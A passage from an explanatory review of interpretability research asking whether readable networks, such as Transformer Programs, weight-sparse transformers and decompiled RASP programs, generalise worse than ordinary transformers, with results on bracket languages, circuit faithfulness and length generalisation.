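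The researchers then set some of the solution by hand and trained the rest. When they fixed which variables each part uses and which keys each head matches, two of three runs reached 99.9% and the third reached 80.8%. They then left one of these settings random at a time.

| Part left random | Accuracy in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9%, 99.9%, 80.8% |
| Variables that the MLP uses | 95.1%, 94.1%, 95.3% |
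| First head's matching table | 99.1%, 83.9%, 78.2% |
| First head's variables | 35.5%, 44.1%, 41.8% |
| Second head's matching table | 37.9%, 40.3%, 18.5% |
| Second head's variables | 17.1%, 13.7%, 20.2% |

The solution was available throughout, so the low scores are failures of optimisation. A plausible explanation is that a head gets a useful learning signal only if its variables and its matching table are both nearly right.

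The case is less clear for brackets. Lee and colleagues wrote perfect programs by hand for both bracket tasks, but these have six layers, while the original networks had at most three and the ones Lee and colleagues trained had at most four. A perfect program with fewer layers may exist, but nobody has shown that it does. Lee and colleagues therefore trained six-layer networks as well. With one bracket type, these got between 90.2% and 97.6% of strings entirely right, all worse than the best shallower network. With two types, they got between 81.9% and 96.5%, and only the best run beat the shallower network's 95.8%.

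If having too few layers had been the main obstacle, six layers should have helped more than they did. Optimisation is therefore the more likely explanation. However, Lee and colleagues point out that the hand-written programs also need large enough lookup tables and variables with enough possible values, so a trained network with the same number of layers may still have been too small in these respects.

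### Accuracy lost as choices become discrete

Some networks find a good solution early in training and lose it as the temperature falls. In one run on an addition task, the network got 90.5% of problems completely right while its choices were still mixtures, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2% right. Later layers had learned to use a blend of several variables, and the program could supply only one of them.

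Further training did not fully restore accuracy, which ended at 56.1%. On the task of counting equally frequent values, all five of Lee and colleagues' networks exceeded 99.8% before their choices became discrete. The final programs scored 32.0%, 77.3%, 92.1%, 96.9% and 100%.

This is the most direct evidence that making a network readable hurts its performance, because it compares networks with themselves before and after they become readable. But the program that kept its 100% shows that a readable network of this size can solve the task at least as well as the mixtures did. The other four had no way to get from their mixtures to a good discrete solution. The experiments also tested only familiar inputs, and a mixture that works on the training distribution might do worse than a discrete rule on other inputs.

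Slower cooling sometimes helps. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature over 100 rounds of training instead of 25, an oversized network's error on the spring task fell from about 0.004 to less than a millionth. Adaptive Transformer Programs, a 2025 successor by Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, instead changes how the mixtures harden into choices. When Lee and colleagues applied their own implementation to frequency ranking, the share of correct labels fell from 81.8% to 65.0%. Their implementation may have differed from the original, and Zhang and colleagues used the same hardening method successfully on simpler tasks.

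### Whether a long program is readable

The best programs for one and two bracket types were 9,975 and 5,406 lines of Python long. Removing code that has no effect reduced them to 892 and 733 lines. Friedman, Wettig and Chen themselves question whether such programs are easier to understand than a network. They suggest reading the larger ones as collections of features that each make sense alone, rather than as a single algorithm.

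When the researchers removed the counting heads, accuracy on the bracket tasks did not fall, and was 99.4% with one bracket type and 99.2% with two. This suggests the learned algorithm may differ from the one a person would expect, since the programs can do without the counting that a textbook solution would be built on. Perhaps a collection of special cases does nearly as well on fifteen brackets. Such a collection would be readable but would generalise badly.

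Lee and colleagues explained one error in a long program for ranking values by frequency, but they did not recover the program's general method for ranking. Their program has 2,145 lines and 96 heads and MLPs. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should answer 4, 3, 1 but answers 4, 4, 1. The researchers traced the mistake to one head, which correctly counts four 4s. At the second position of the answer, the classifier's weights for this count subtract 8.6 from the score for 3 but only 1.4 from the score for 4, and 4 gets the higher score.

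Shorter programs are more useful. In a task of counting how often each value occurs, one program scored 100% on its test set but output 6 when given seven copies of the same value. Lee and colleagues could see from the code that it counted to seven correctly but had no label for 7, because no training example had required one. They added examples with counts of six and seven and retrained five networks, all of which were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs. Readability had not made the original network generalise better, but it had helped the researchers find the problem with the training data.

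Zhang and colleagues get shorter programs by fitting a formula to each part of the network. One network learned to report whether the last two digits of a binary sequence differ, and its code simplifies to x + y − 2xy, where x and y are those digits. Unlike a Transformer Program's code, a fitted formula only approximates the network, though the errors here were tiny. On balanced brackets, the extracted program was 98% accurate, one of the few results short of 100%. The inputs had a fixed length of 10, so this too is an in-distribution result. They compared their programs with those from a recurrent network, not with an ordinary transformer.

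### A readable network that generalises to greater depth

Constraints can also improve generalisation. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer network that runs repeatedly on its own output. It evaluates expressions in which brackets mark every operation, and has 280 to 4,416 parameters, depending on the task.

Each pass evaluates the innermost brackets. In ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)), the network first finds the deepest parts, (1 OR 0) and (NOT 0), by adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. Attention then gathers the symbols within each part, and an MLP looks up the result. Both parts become 1, leaving (1 AND 1), which the second pass reduces to 1. The network stops when no brackets remain. Unlike the hand-built two-layer networks, this one has no limit on nesting depth and needs only one more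 pass for each extra level.

The researchers trained on expressions of depth 1 and 2 and tested on depths 3 to 30, with 100 expressions at each depth. For comparison, they trained standard transformers that also apply one layer repeatedly, and gave them the number of passes to make. The table shows the range across three kinds of position encoding and includes only networks that had learned the training depths.

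| Task | Guessing | Constrained network, depths 3–30 | Standard, depth 3 | Standard, depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, last digit of the result | 10% | 100% | 10–23% | 0–5% |
| True-or-false logic | 50% | 100% | 50–61% | 12–48% |
| Operations on lists of digits | 10% | 100% | 37–43% | 7–12% |

Training reached the exact solution from 28 of 30 random starts. This is far better than the results of Friedman and colleagues' ordinary networks on deeper bracket strings, but the expressions here contain only one type of bracket.

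The finished network is largely readable. The numbers that control bracket counting exactly match those in the researchers' hand-written solution. The attention tables contain only zeros and ones, but they often differ from the hand-written tables. The MLP is an ordinary dense network, but in the logic task it handles only eight valid cases, so a person can list what it does in each.

However, the network is readable mainly because Ito and colleagues built most of the algorithm into it. They designed the bracket counting, the restriction to the deepest parts and the stopping rule, and the network learned only the details. The training targets also followed their procedure, with the answer at the position of the outermost operator and zeros everywhere else. The standard transformers had none of this structure. The experiment therefore shows that a readable network can generalise perfectly,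 but not that readability produced the improvement. To test that, one would keep the bracket counting and the repeated passes but replace the discrete attention and values with continuous ones.

The study may also help explain why Transformer Programs are hard to train. Ito and colleagues' network makes discrete choices from the first training step, rather than starting with mixtures that gradually harden, and training computes the parameter updates as if those choices were continuous. Later parts of the network therefore never learn to rely on mixtures that will disappear. When the researchers tried the kind of mixture that Transformer Programs use, training was much less stable and did not reliably reach the exact solution. They give no figures for this comparison, and nobody seems to have tried their method on Transformer Programs.

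*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of discreteness. Its system turns a task into a sequence of symbols from a learned vocabulary, which a neural interpreter carries out. The full system scored 97% on unfamiliar combinations of operations. Removing the sampling that pushes the interpreter towards discrete choices reduced the score to 5%, and removing it from the part that writes the symbols reduced the score to 76%. Lowering the temperature too quickly was also very harmful. Pressure towards discrete choices can therefore greatly improve generalisation, though some of the benefit may come from the random noise that sampling adds. These results are not evidence about readability, because a learned symbol can be discrete without a person knowing what it means.

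## Sparse weights and what they cost in performance

A Transformer Program is restricted so tightly that it can be converted into code, whereas weight-sparse transformers keep the usual architecture and mainly limit the number of non-zero weights. There is a general argument that such restrictions must reduce performance, and several groups have measured by how much. But most of their measurements use text similar to the training data, so they are only indirect evidence about generalisation.

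### The argument from superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "inside a string" or "the last open bracket is square". According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. These directions overlap, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated features, which makes the neuron hard to interpret.

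Two neurons can represent three features, for example, if the directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. A later neuron can read A by taking the dot product of the activations with A's direction. The result is 1 if only A is present and −0.5 if only B or only C is present, so setting negative values to zero leaves a signal only for A. But if A and B occur together, the dot product for each falls to 0.5, and if all three are present, the activations cancel and no feature is detected. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

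The post *Interpretability isn't Free* argues that a readable network should perform worse than an unrestricted one of the same size and architecture. If training produces more features than neurons because the extra features reduce the loss, a network limited to one feature per neuron has to give some of them up. With two neurons, for example, it could keep only two of three features.

This conclusion depends on the task having more useful features than the network has neurons. That is plausible for English or computer code, but less so for matching brackets, which Yao and colleagues' hand-built network does with vectors whose size grows only with log k. The conclusion also depends on how tangled the neurons of ordinary networks are. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features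 as a sparse autoencoder's. Neurons that are seldom active can still have several meanings, but the result suggests that ordinary neurons may be less of an obstacle than the argument assumes. Finally, training may not have used the neurons well. Someone replying to the post suggested that separate modules with clear interfaces might help a network escape a poor solution, in which case it could be more readable without performing worse.

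A larger network could have enough neurons for every feature, but the post gives two reasons to doubt that this would avoid superposition. The number of neurons might have to grow exponentially, because a network could use each combination of active neurons for a different feature. There may also be no limit to the number of useful features, since ever finer distinctions keep lowering the loss a little. If so, a network of any size would benefit from superposition. A large readable network might still match a smaller opaque one, but experiments are needed to find out how much larger it has to be.

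### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code with most of the weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix. For example, if a matrix had the entries 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 and they kept half of them, they would keep 0.9 and −0.7. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because training still computes an update for every weight before the next selection.

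Training begins with a dense network, in which nearly all weights are non-zero, and usually reduces the number of non-zero weights to the target over the first half of the run. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 remains non-zero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the network less likely to spread a feature over many of them. The researchers also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point to be non-zero.

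To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could solve it. The parts of a circuit, which they call nodes, are single neurons, attention channels and points where a layer reads or writes one number.

The search uses mean ablation, which fixes the activation of every node outside the circuit at its average over the training data, so those nodes carry no information about the current input. The search trains an on-off switch for each node by gradient descent, penalising both wrong answers and the number of nodes kept. The circuit has to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The readability score is the average number of connections in these circuits.

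### Circuit size against pretraining loss

Gao and colleagues measure capability by pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token of code like that in the training data. A sparse network had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of a dense network with comparable pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit from a sparse network severely damaged its performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time.

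When the researchers held the total number of weights fixed and allowed fewer of them to be non-zero, circuits became smaller but pretraining loss rose. Plotting circuit size against loss gives a capability-interpretability frontier, a curve along which a network can improve in one respect only by getting worse in the other. The argument from superposition predicts this trade-off at a fixed size.

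Widening the networks while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both loss and circuit size across the whole frontier. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 10,000 non-zero weights has an average of ten per row. With 2,000 rows, the average is five, so each neuron has fewer connections to interpret. The wider network also has more possible positions for its non-zero weights.

A larger network can therefore offset the performance lost to sparse weights, but so far only over a limited range. Gao and colleagues report that keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains a challenge. They also found that training on more data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

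Weight-sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense networks of comparable capability. This is partly because modern chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights break up the blocks. On an H100, a widely used AI chip, the units for dense blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Even a purpose-built chip would need extra wiring to route each weight separately, so Gao and colleagues expect that sparse networks will never be as efficient as dense ones. A member of the team writes in the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train special networks is a downside they accept because it makes the circuits so clean.

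Readable networks would be inefficient to train and run even if they generalised perfectly. To avoid this inefficiency, Gao and colleagues also trained sparse networks alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse network's representation of which quotation mark had opened a string, then translated the change into the dense network. The dense network's probability of closing the string with the other mark rose steeply. A similar change in a second task had a weaker effect. This method keeps the dense network's efficiency, but the sparse network is a simplified proxy, and researchers would have to check whether it remains faithful to the dense network on unfamiliar inputs.

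### A bracket counter with predictable failures

One of the 20 tasks is to close a list in Python. The list `[1, 2` needs `]`, and the nested list `[[1, 2` needs `]]`, which the network treats as a single token. Gao and colleagues found a circuit that does this in three steps.

1. The embedding of an opening bracket activates a few channels that act as bracket detectors.
2. An attention head in layer 2 gives nearly equal weight to every token so far and averages the detectors. The strength of the result represents the depth of the list.
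3. A head in layer 4 compares this depth signal with a fixed threshold. If the signal is strong enough, the head raises the probability of `]]`.

The second step resembles the uniform attention that the hand-built two-layer networks use to compute depth. Those networks then cancel the division by the number of tokens, but in this circuit the signal shrinks as the text gets longer. As Gao and colleagues describe it, the circuit also counts opening brackets anywhere in the text, including ones that aren't part of the list.

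Both weaknesses cause errors that a reader can predict. In the following invented example, each opening bracket contributes 1 to the average and the threshold is 0.15.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` | `]` |
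| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` | `]]` |

Gao and colleagues predicted two kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them. An unmatched bracket in a code comment made the network close a flat list with two brackets. Long nested lists made the full network predict a single bracket, and these errors varied with the strength of the depth signal. The mechanism is interpretable but generalises badly to these inputs.

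Dense networks of similar capability also failed on long nested lists, so the readable network's failure isn't evidence that it generalises badly because it is readable. Ordinary training on this kind of code apparently produces the weakness in both, but the researchers could predict it only in the readable network. The shared weakness suggests that the dense networks average brackets too, though different mechanisms could fail on the same inputs.

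*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) found little overlap between circuits in dense and sparse networks trained to predict the next step of a formal proof. Sheng and Fu grouped the connections in each circuit by layer and type, then compared the ten most important groups in a dense network with those in one that had 75% of its weights at zero. On a scale from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical), the overlap was 0.163, close to the 0.155 or so expected by chance. But two networks could use the same method, such as averaging brackets, with entirely different attention heads. In a pair of examples that Sheng and Fu examined closely, the dense and sparse circuits did follow the same broad route through different components.

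The bracket circuit is also an unusually favourable case. Gao and colleagues hand-picked the three circuits they studied because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of work. They merged some redundant parts of the bracket circuit and left 59 other components out of the description. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could easily trace the circuit without examples of the task.

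### Circuits that generalise differently from their network

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated their approach with networks trained on short stories. The sparse networks had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse networks had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

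Drori then used pruning to find a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. There was no reason for the network to learn the nonsense rule, so pruning must have assembled a circuit for it from parts that normally do something else.

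Another task shows how this can affect generalisation. In a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. Drori pruned the network using only prompts in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can solve these either by matching the first name or by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The second method is a shortcut that fails when both people have the same gender.

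The full sparse network was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they were the same, so it cannot have relied on the shortcut alone. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 of the resulting circuits reached the target loss. Many of these small, readable circuits generalised far worse than the full network, giving almost no probability to the right pronoun when the genders were the same.

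Like Friedman and colleagues' SVD copies, these circuits are reduced versions of a network, not separately trained models. But their failures make the frontier less certain, because it uses circuit size to measure readability. Pruning can make circuits look smaller than they are by taking advantage of layer normalisation. Removing nodes shortens the network's vectors, and the final normalisation then scales up the little that remains. When Drori prevented this by fixing the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

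Drori mostly set removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, though these would have had about 100 nodes even for choosing between "he" and "she". The criticism may therefore apply less strongly to the original circuits. Drori also attributes the problem to the pruning method, not to weight-sparse training, and proposes checking whether sparse networks still have smaller circuits when the pruned circuits must pass a stricter test of faithfulness.

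### Why pretraining loss does not measure generalisation

The frontier plots pretraining loss against circuit size, and neither measures performance on unfamiliar inputs. Pretraining loss is an average over all tokens, so rare failures barely affect it. If one token in 10,000 closes a deeply nested list, and a network gives the right token a probability of 1% instead of 99%, its average loss rises by less than 0.0005. Two networks with almost the same pretraining loss could therefore handle deep nesting very differently.

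Superposition even gives some reason to expect sparse networks to generalise better. Overlapping directions cause few errors as long as features that interfere with each other seldom occur together in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs may combine features in new ways, which should cause less interference in a network with less overlap. But a network that represents fewer features to avoid overlap may lack one that an unfamiliar input requires, and either effect could be stronger.

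Sheng and Fu's experiments come closest to testing this. They trained eight-layer networks with about 416 million weights at five levels of sparsity, from dense to 90% zeros, and repeated the training from three random starts at each level. When the training problems had a narrow range of formats, the 75% sparse networks remained accurate. Training on a wider range of formats reduced accuracy after the first, supervised stage, especially at 75% sparsity. Sparse networks may have less capacity for varied data, but Sheng and Fu single out 75% sparsity rather than 90%, so the loss may not increase steadily with sparsity.

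Those tests used new problems of the same kinds as in training. Sheng and Fu also tested networks at two sparsity levels on problems with changed formats, different irrelevant premises and deeper proofs, to mark the limits of their claims about circuits. None of their main findings is about whether sparse networks generalise better or worse than dense ones. Their networks are also matched in size, whereas a fair comparison would match them in accuracy on familiar problems.

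A cleaner test would be to train dense and weight-sparse networks on the bracket language Dyck-(20, 10) until they were equally accurate on held-out strings, then compare them on strings nested 11 and 12 deep, beyond the training limit of 10. If the sparse networks needed more total weights to reach the same accuracy, testing dense networks of that larger size would show whether any difference came from sparsity or size.

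### The readability of single weights

A small circuit explains what part of a network does in one task, but the same part may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore asked whether a person can understand single weights across the whole training distribution. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. One rule might be "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word".

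To test a rule, they kept the weight only where the rule applies and removed it everywhere else. Suppose the network's loss is normally 2.000 and rises to 2.010 without the weight. If keeping the weight only where the rule applies gives a loss of 2.001, the rule accounts for 90% of the effect. They also ran the reverse test, keeping the weight only where the rule does not apply, which should lower the loss very little. A weight counted as interpretable if its rule accounted for at least 75% of the effect, the reverse test recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of all tokens.

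| Network | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to non-zero weights in the MLP layers. Drori's two networks give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. Gao and colleagues' network was trained on Python and Pythia-70m on general text, so some of the difference between them may come from the data.

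On the strictest test, a weight in Drori's sparse network was about six times as likely to be interpretable as one in the dense network, but more than 90% of the sparse network's non-zero weights still failed. The pass rate was higher, at about a quarter, for weights in the sparse networks that had a large effect on the loss. A rule of this kind also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

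The first column alone is misleading about the dense networks. About one in eight of their weights seemed interpretable on the text the language model had seen, but nearly all of those explanations proved unreliable on new samples. The new samples came from the same distribution, so the test does not show whether even the reliable explanations would hold on unfamiliar kinds of text.

### Wider networks with fewer active neurons

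Researchers can also restrict how many neurons are active at once, without forcing any weights to zero. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 five-layer networks on simple children's stories. In each MLP, only the K most active neurons could pass on their values, and M set the number of neurons as a multiple of 256. Across the networks, the loss on new stories approximately followed

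loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3% at a fixed width. Making the MLP about 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. Widening the MLP is therefore a way to answer the superposition argument, and the measured extra width it requires is fairly small.

The required increase in width is larger if one starts from an ordinary network with no limit on active neurons. Korznikov and colleagues' main sparse network has 8,192 neurons in each MLP, of which 8 can be active at a time. The dense network with the same loss has 1,024, so the sparse one needed eight times the width. Much wider networks may not help as much as the formula implies, because some neurons stop being active. With 8 active neurons, 3.5% of neurons were unused at the width of the main network and 22.9% at twice that width.

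The sparse network's neurons were much easier to interpret. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron from the text that activated it most, then used the description to guess which other passages would activate it. Random guessing would be right half the time. The model's guesses were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse network, 60.5% for the dense network with equal loss and 66.7% for a dense network of equal width. The improvement came mainly from limiting how many neurons were active rather than from the extra width. All of these networks used the same random seed, and loss was again measured on stories like those in training.

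### Readable concepts in a large language model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) disputes that making a much larger model readable must greatly reduce its performance. The paper comes from Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. Just before its output, the model expresses its internal state as a sum of contributions from human-understandable concepts, plus a part that the concepts do not capture. A user can see how much each concept contributed to a word and can strengthen or weaken that concept.

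The researchers trained models with and without this concept module over a thousandfold range of computing budgets and with two ways of generating text. They report that the module imposes a small penalty that stays the same as models grow. The module accounts for 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B, and they expect that share to fall below 1% in the largest models. By their own measures, the models also became easier to interpret as they grew.

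Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to readability. Comparing matched models with and without the concept module gives better evidence. But the researchers describe the performance penalty as a fixed shift in the exponents of their scaling laws. If those exponents determine how fast the loss falls as computation increases, even a small shift would lead to a large gap with enough additional computation. These are also the developer's claims about its own product.

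Performance may suffer little because the restriction leaves most of the network unchanged. The concept module sits between an ordinary transformer and the output, so a user can see which concepts led to a word but not how the transformer arrived at them. If such a model closed a nested list wrongly, its concepts might show that it had mistaken the list for a flat one, but not that it had averaged the brackets over too many tokens. Knowing about that averaging allowed Gao and colleagues to predict the error.

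## Programs extracted from networks that handle longer inputs

Forcing a network to be readable also changes how it trains, so the results for discrete programs and sparse weights are weak evidence about ordinary networks that happen to be readable. Huang and colleagues trained ordinary small transformers, tried to rewrite each one as a short program, and examined how success in rewriting a network related to its accuracy on longer inputs. The networks they could rewrite were mostly the ones that generalised, which counts against the claim that readable networks generalise worse. Their method favours this result in several ways, but comparisons between networks trained on the same task still mostly support it.

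### Short programs and longer inputs

RASP describes a transformer's computation with a few operations on whole sequences. `select` sets how strongly each position attends to every other, `aggregate` averages values with the resulting weights, and element-wise operations work on each position separately, as an MLP does. For example, to find the most frequent letter in a string, a program can average all the letters with equal weights, which gives each letter's share of the string, and output the letter with the largest share. This program works on strings of any length because none of its steps depend on length.

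Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, trace the link between RASP programs and length generalisation to a 2024 conjecture by Zhou and colleagues that transformers generalise to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that have a short solution in a restricted version of RASP. In 2025, Xinting Huang and colleagues made this requirement precise with C-RASP, a version in which programs can combine information from different positions only by counting the earlier positions that meet some condition. Their proof concerns an idealised learner that always picks the simplest transformer consistent with every input up to a certain length. If the task has a C-RASP program, this learner handles all longer inputs correctly once that length is large enough.

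Yang and colleagues give a six-line C-RASP program for Dyck-(1, 4). It checks that the depth stays between 0 and 4 throughout the string and is 0 at the end.

The conjecture is about tasks, so a transformer could generalise on a task that has a short program and still use a different, unreadable method. To find out which methods trained networks use, Huang and colleagues needed a way to turn a network back into a program, which they call decompiling.

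### From a trained network to a program

Their target language, D-RASP, keeps softmax attention so that it can reproduce a transformer exactly. In the first layer, the vector at each position is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. Write tᵢ and pᵢ for the token and position at i, E and P for the two embedding matrices, and Q and K for the query and key matrices. The attention score from position i to position s is

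score(i, s) = (E tᵢ + P pᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (E tₛ + P pₛ)

Multiplying this out gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a `select` line with its own table. The token-with-token table, EᵀQᵀKE, has a row and a column for every token, so a person can look up how strongly `]` attends to `[`. The head's output likewise splits into an average of tokens and an average of positions. Repeating this layer by layer produces a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network.

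Layer normalisation gets in the way, because it divides a whole vector by a number that depends on all the paths at once. Huang and colleagues therefore replace

(x − mean) γ / √(variance + ε) + β  with  (x − mean) γ′ + β

where γ′ is constant. If this hardly changes the network's behaviour, the translation is faithful. It is also enormous. A network with one layer and four heads becomes 56 lines, and one with four layers of four heads becomes 16,201,616.

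The second step removes everything that makes little difference. Each connection gets a trainable gate, and training penalises both the number of open gates and any change in the network's predictions. A learned constant replaces whatever a closed gate cuts off. The researchers prune large groups of connections before separating the individual paths, so they never have to write out the 16 million lines. On the task of finding the most frequent letter, the 56-line and 16-million-line translations shrank to the same three lines.

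Finally, the method replaces the remaining tables and MLPs, where possible, with simple primitives such as "attend to the previous position" or "keep only the largest entry". This succeeded for 34% of the `select` tables, 30% of the tables that produce the output, and 19% of the MLPs. A person has to study heat maps or sample inputs to understand the rest, and a single line of a program may contain a whole MLP.

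The finished program must still match the network on at least 90% of inputs. Huang and colleagues check this at lengths up to 150, though the networks trained only on lengths up to 50.

### A four-line program for nested brackets

One of the shortest bracket programs comes from a network with one layer and two heads, trained on Dyck-(1, 4) to predict every symbol that could legally come next. In simplified notation, it is:

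```
shares  = aggregate(all tokens so far, equal weights)
scores  = mlp(shares)
logits  = scores
allowed = sigmoid(logits)
```

The first line computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start symbol among the tokens so far. The start symbol occurs once, so its share works as a unit of measurement, much as in the hand-built network with uniform attention. Huang and colleagues inferred three rules from the MLP's outputs on sample inputs. Another opening bracket is legal if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of the start symbol. A closing bracket is legal if there are more opening brackets than closing ones, and the string may end if the two are equal.

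| Prefix | Start symbol | `(` | `)` | `(` next? | `)` next? | End? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| `(()(` | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| `((((` | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | No | Yes | No |
| `(())` | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes | No | Yes |

Unlike Yang and colleagues' C-RASP program, this one never checks whether earlier positions were legal. It gives the same output for `)(` as for `()` because the shares are the same in both. The network could do without that check because every training string was correctly nested.

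The three rules are exact at any length, but the MLP only approximates them. In a string of n tokens, one extra bracket changes the shares by about 1/n, so the MLP has to distinguish smaller differences as strings get longer. The network was right at every position in 98.3% of strings with 101 to 150 tokens, and the program matched it on 99% of strings. These results don't show that the network would still follow the rules at length 10,000.

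The other depth limits gave less tidy results. The network for a depth of 2 gives opening and closing brackets unequal attention and corrects for this later, yet it made no errors on strings of up to 150 tokens. The program for a depth of 12 has 14 lines and two MLPs, one of which partly corrects the other's mistakes. The network for a depth of 3 also made no errors on the longest strings, but the extraction failed because the network did not work with linear layer normalisation.

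All these languages have a single bracket type, so counting is enough. None of the extracted programs has to recover the type of the bracket at the top of the stack, which is the hard part of Dyck-(20, 10).

### Which networks could be rewritten

Huang and colleagues trained networks on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages. They tried many network sizes and training settings for each and kept the network that generalised best, along with some others for comparison. During training, they started the position numbering at random offsets so that all 150 position encodings were trained. Failures on longer inputs are therefore not simply due to untrained encodings. In the table, a network counts as generalising if it got at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens entirely right.

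| Networks | Rewritten as a program | Not rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, generalised | 13 | 0 |
| Algorithmic tasks, did not generalise | 0 | 18 |
| Formal languages, generalised | 9 | 5 |
| Formal languages, did not generalise | 0 | 3 |

The perfect split on the algorithmic tasks is less impressive than it looks, because 10 of the 18 failures are snapshots of two networks taken before they finished training, and another three come from tasks on which no network generalised. The remaining five are the most useful, since each has a counterpart that learned the same task, was also 100% accurate on lengths up to 50, and did generalise.

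| Task | Rewritten network | Accuracy at 101–150 | Network not rewritten | Accuracy at 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three interleaved majority votes | 4 layers, 1 head | 97.9% | 2 layers, 2 heads | 19.5% |
| Count from one number to another | 1 layer, 4 heads | 94.8% | 1 layer, 4 heads | 0% |
| Copy a string without repeated tokens | 2 layers, 1 head | 99.1% | 4 layers, 4 heads | 0% |
| Copy such a string backwards | 2 layers, 1 head | 99.2% | 2 layers, 4 heads | 0% |
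| Copy a string without repeated pairs | 2 layers, 4 heads | 99.7% | 4 layers, 2 heads | 0% |

The two counting networks have the same size and differ only in their learning rate, so this pair comes close to the comparison needed to test the claim. The more readable network generalised far better. In the other pairs, the architecture could explain the differences in both readability and generalisation.

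Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight tasks, changing nothing but the random seed.

| Task | Generalised (of 10) | Rewritten (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 |
| Majority of zeros and ones | 10 | 10 |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 0 | 2 |
| Count | 1 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 |
| Copy, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 |
| Copy, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 |
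| Copy backwards | 8 | 9 |

These runs hold architecture and training data constant. For counting and for copying without repeated tokens, as many networks generalised as could be rewritten as programs, presumably because they were the same networks. But two of the majority-vote networks became programs although none of the ten generalised, at least one backwards-copying network also became a program without generalising, and three networks that generalised on strings without repeated pairs could not be rewritten. Huang and colleagues write in a summary for a wider audience that networks which do not generalise to longer inputs cannot be decompiled, but their own results show that this claim is too strong.

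### Program sizes and match accuracy

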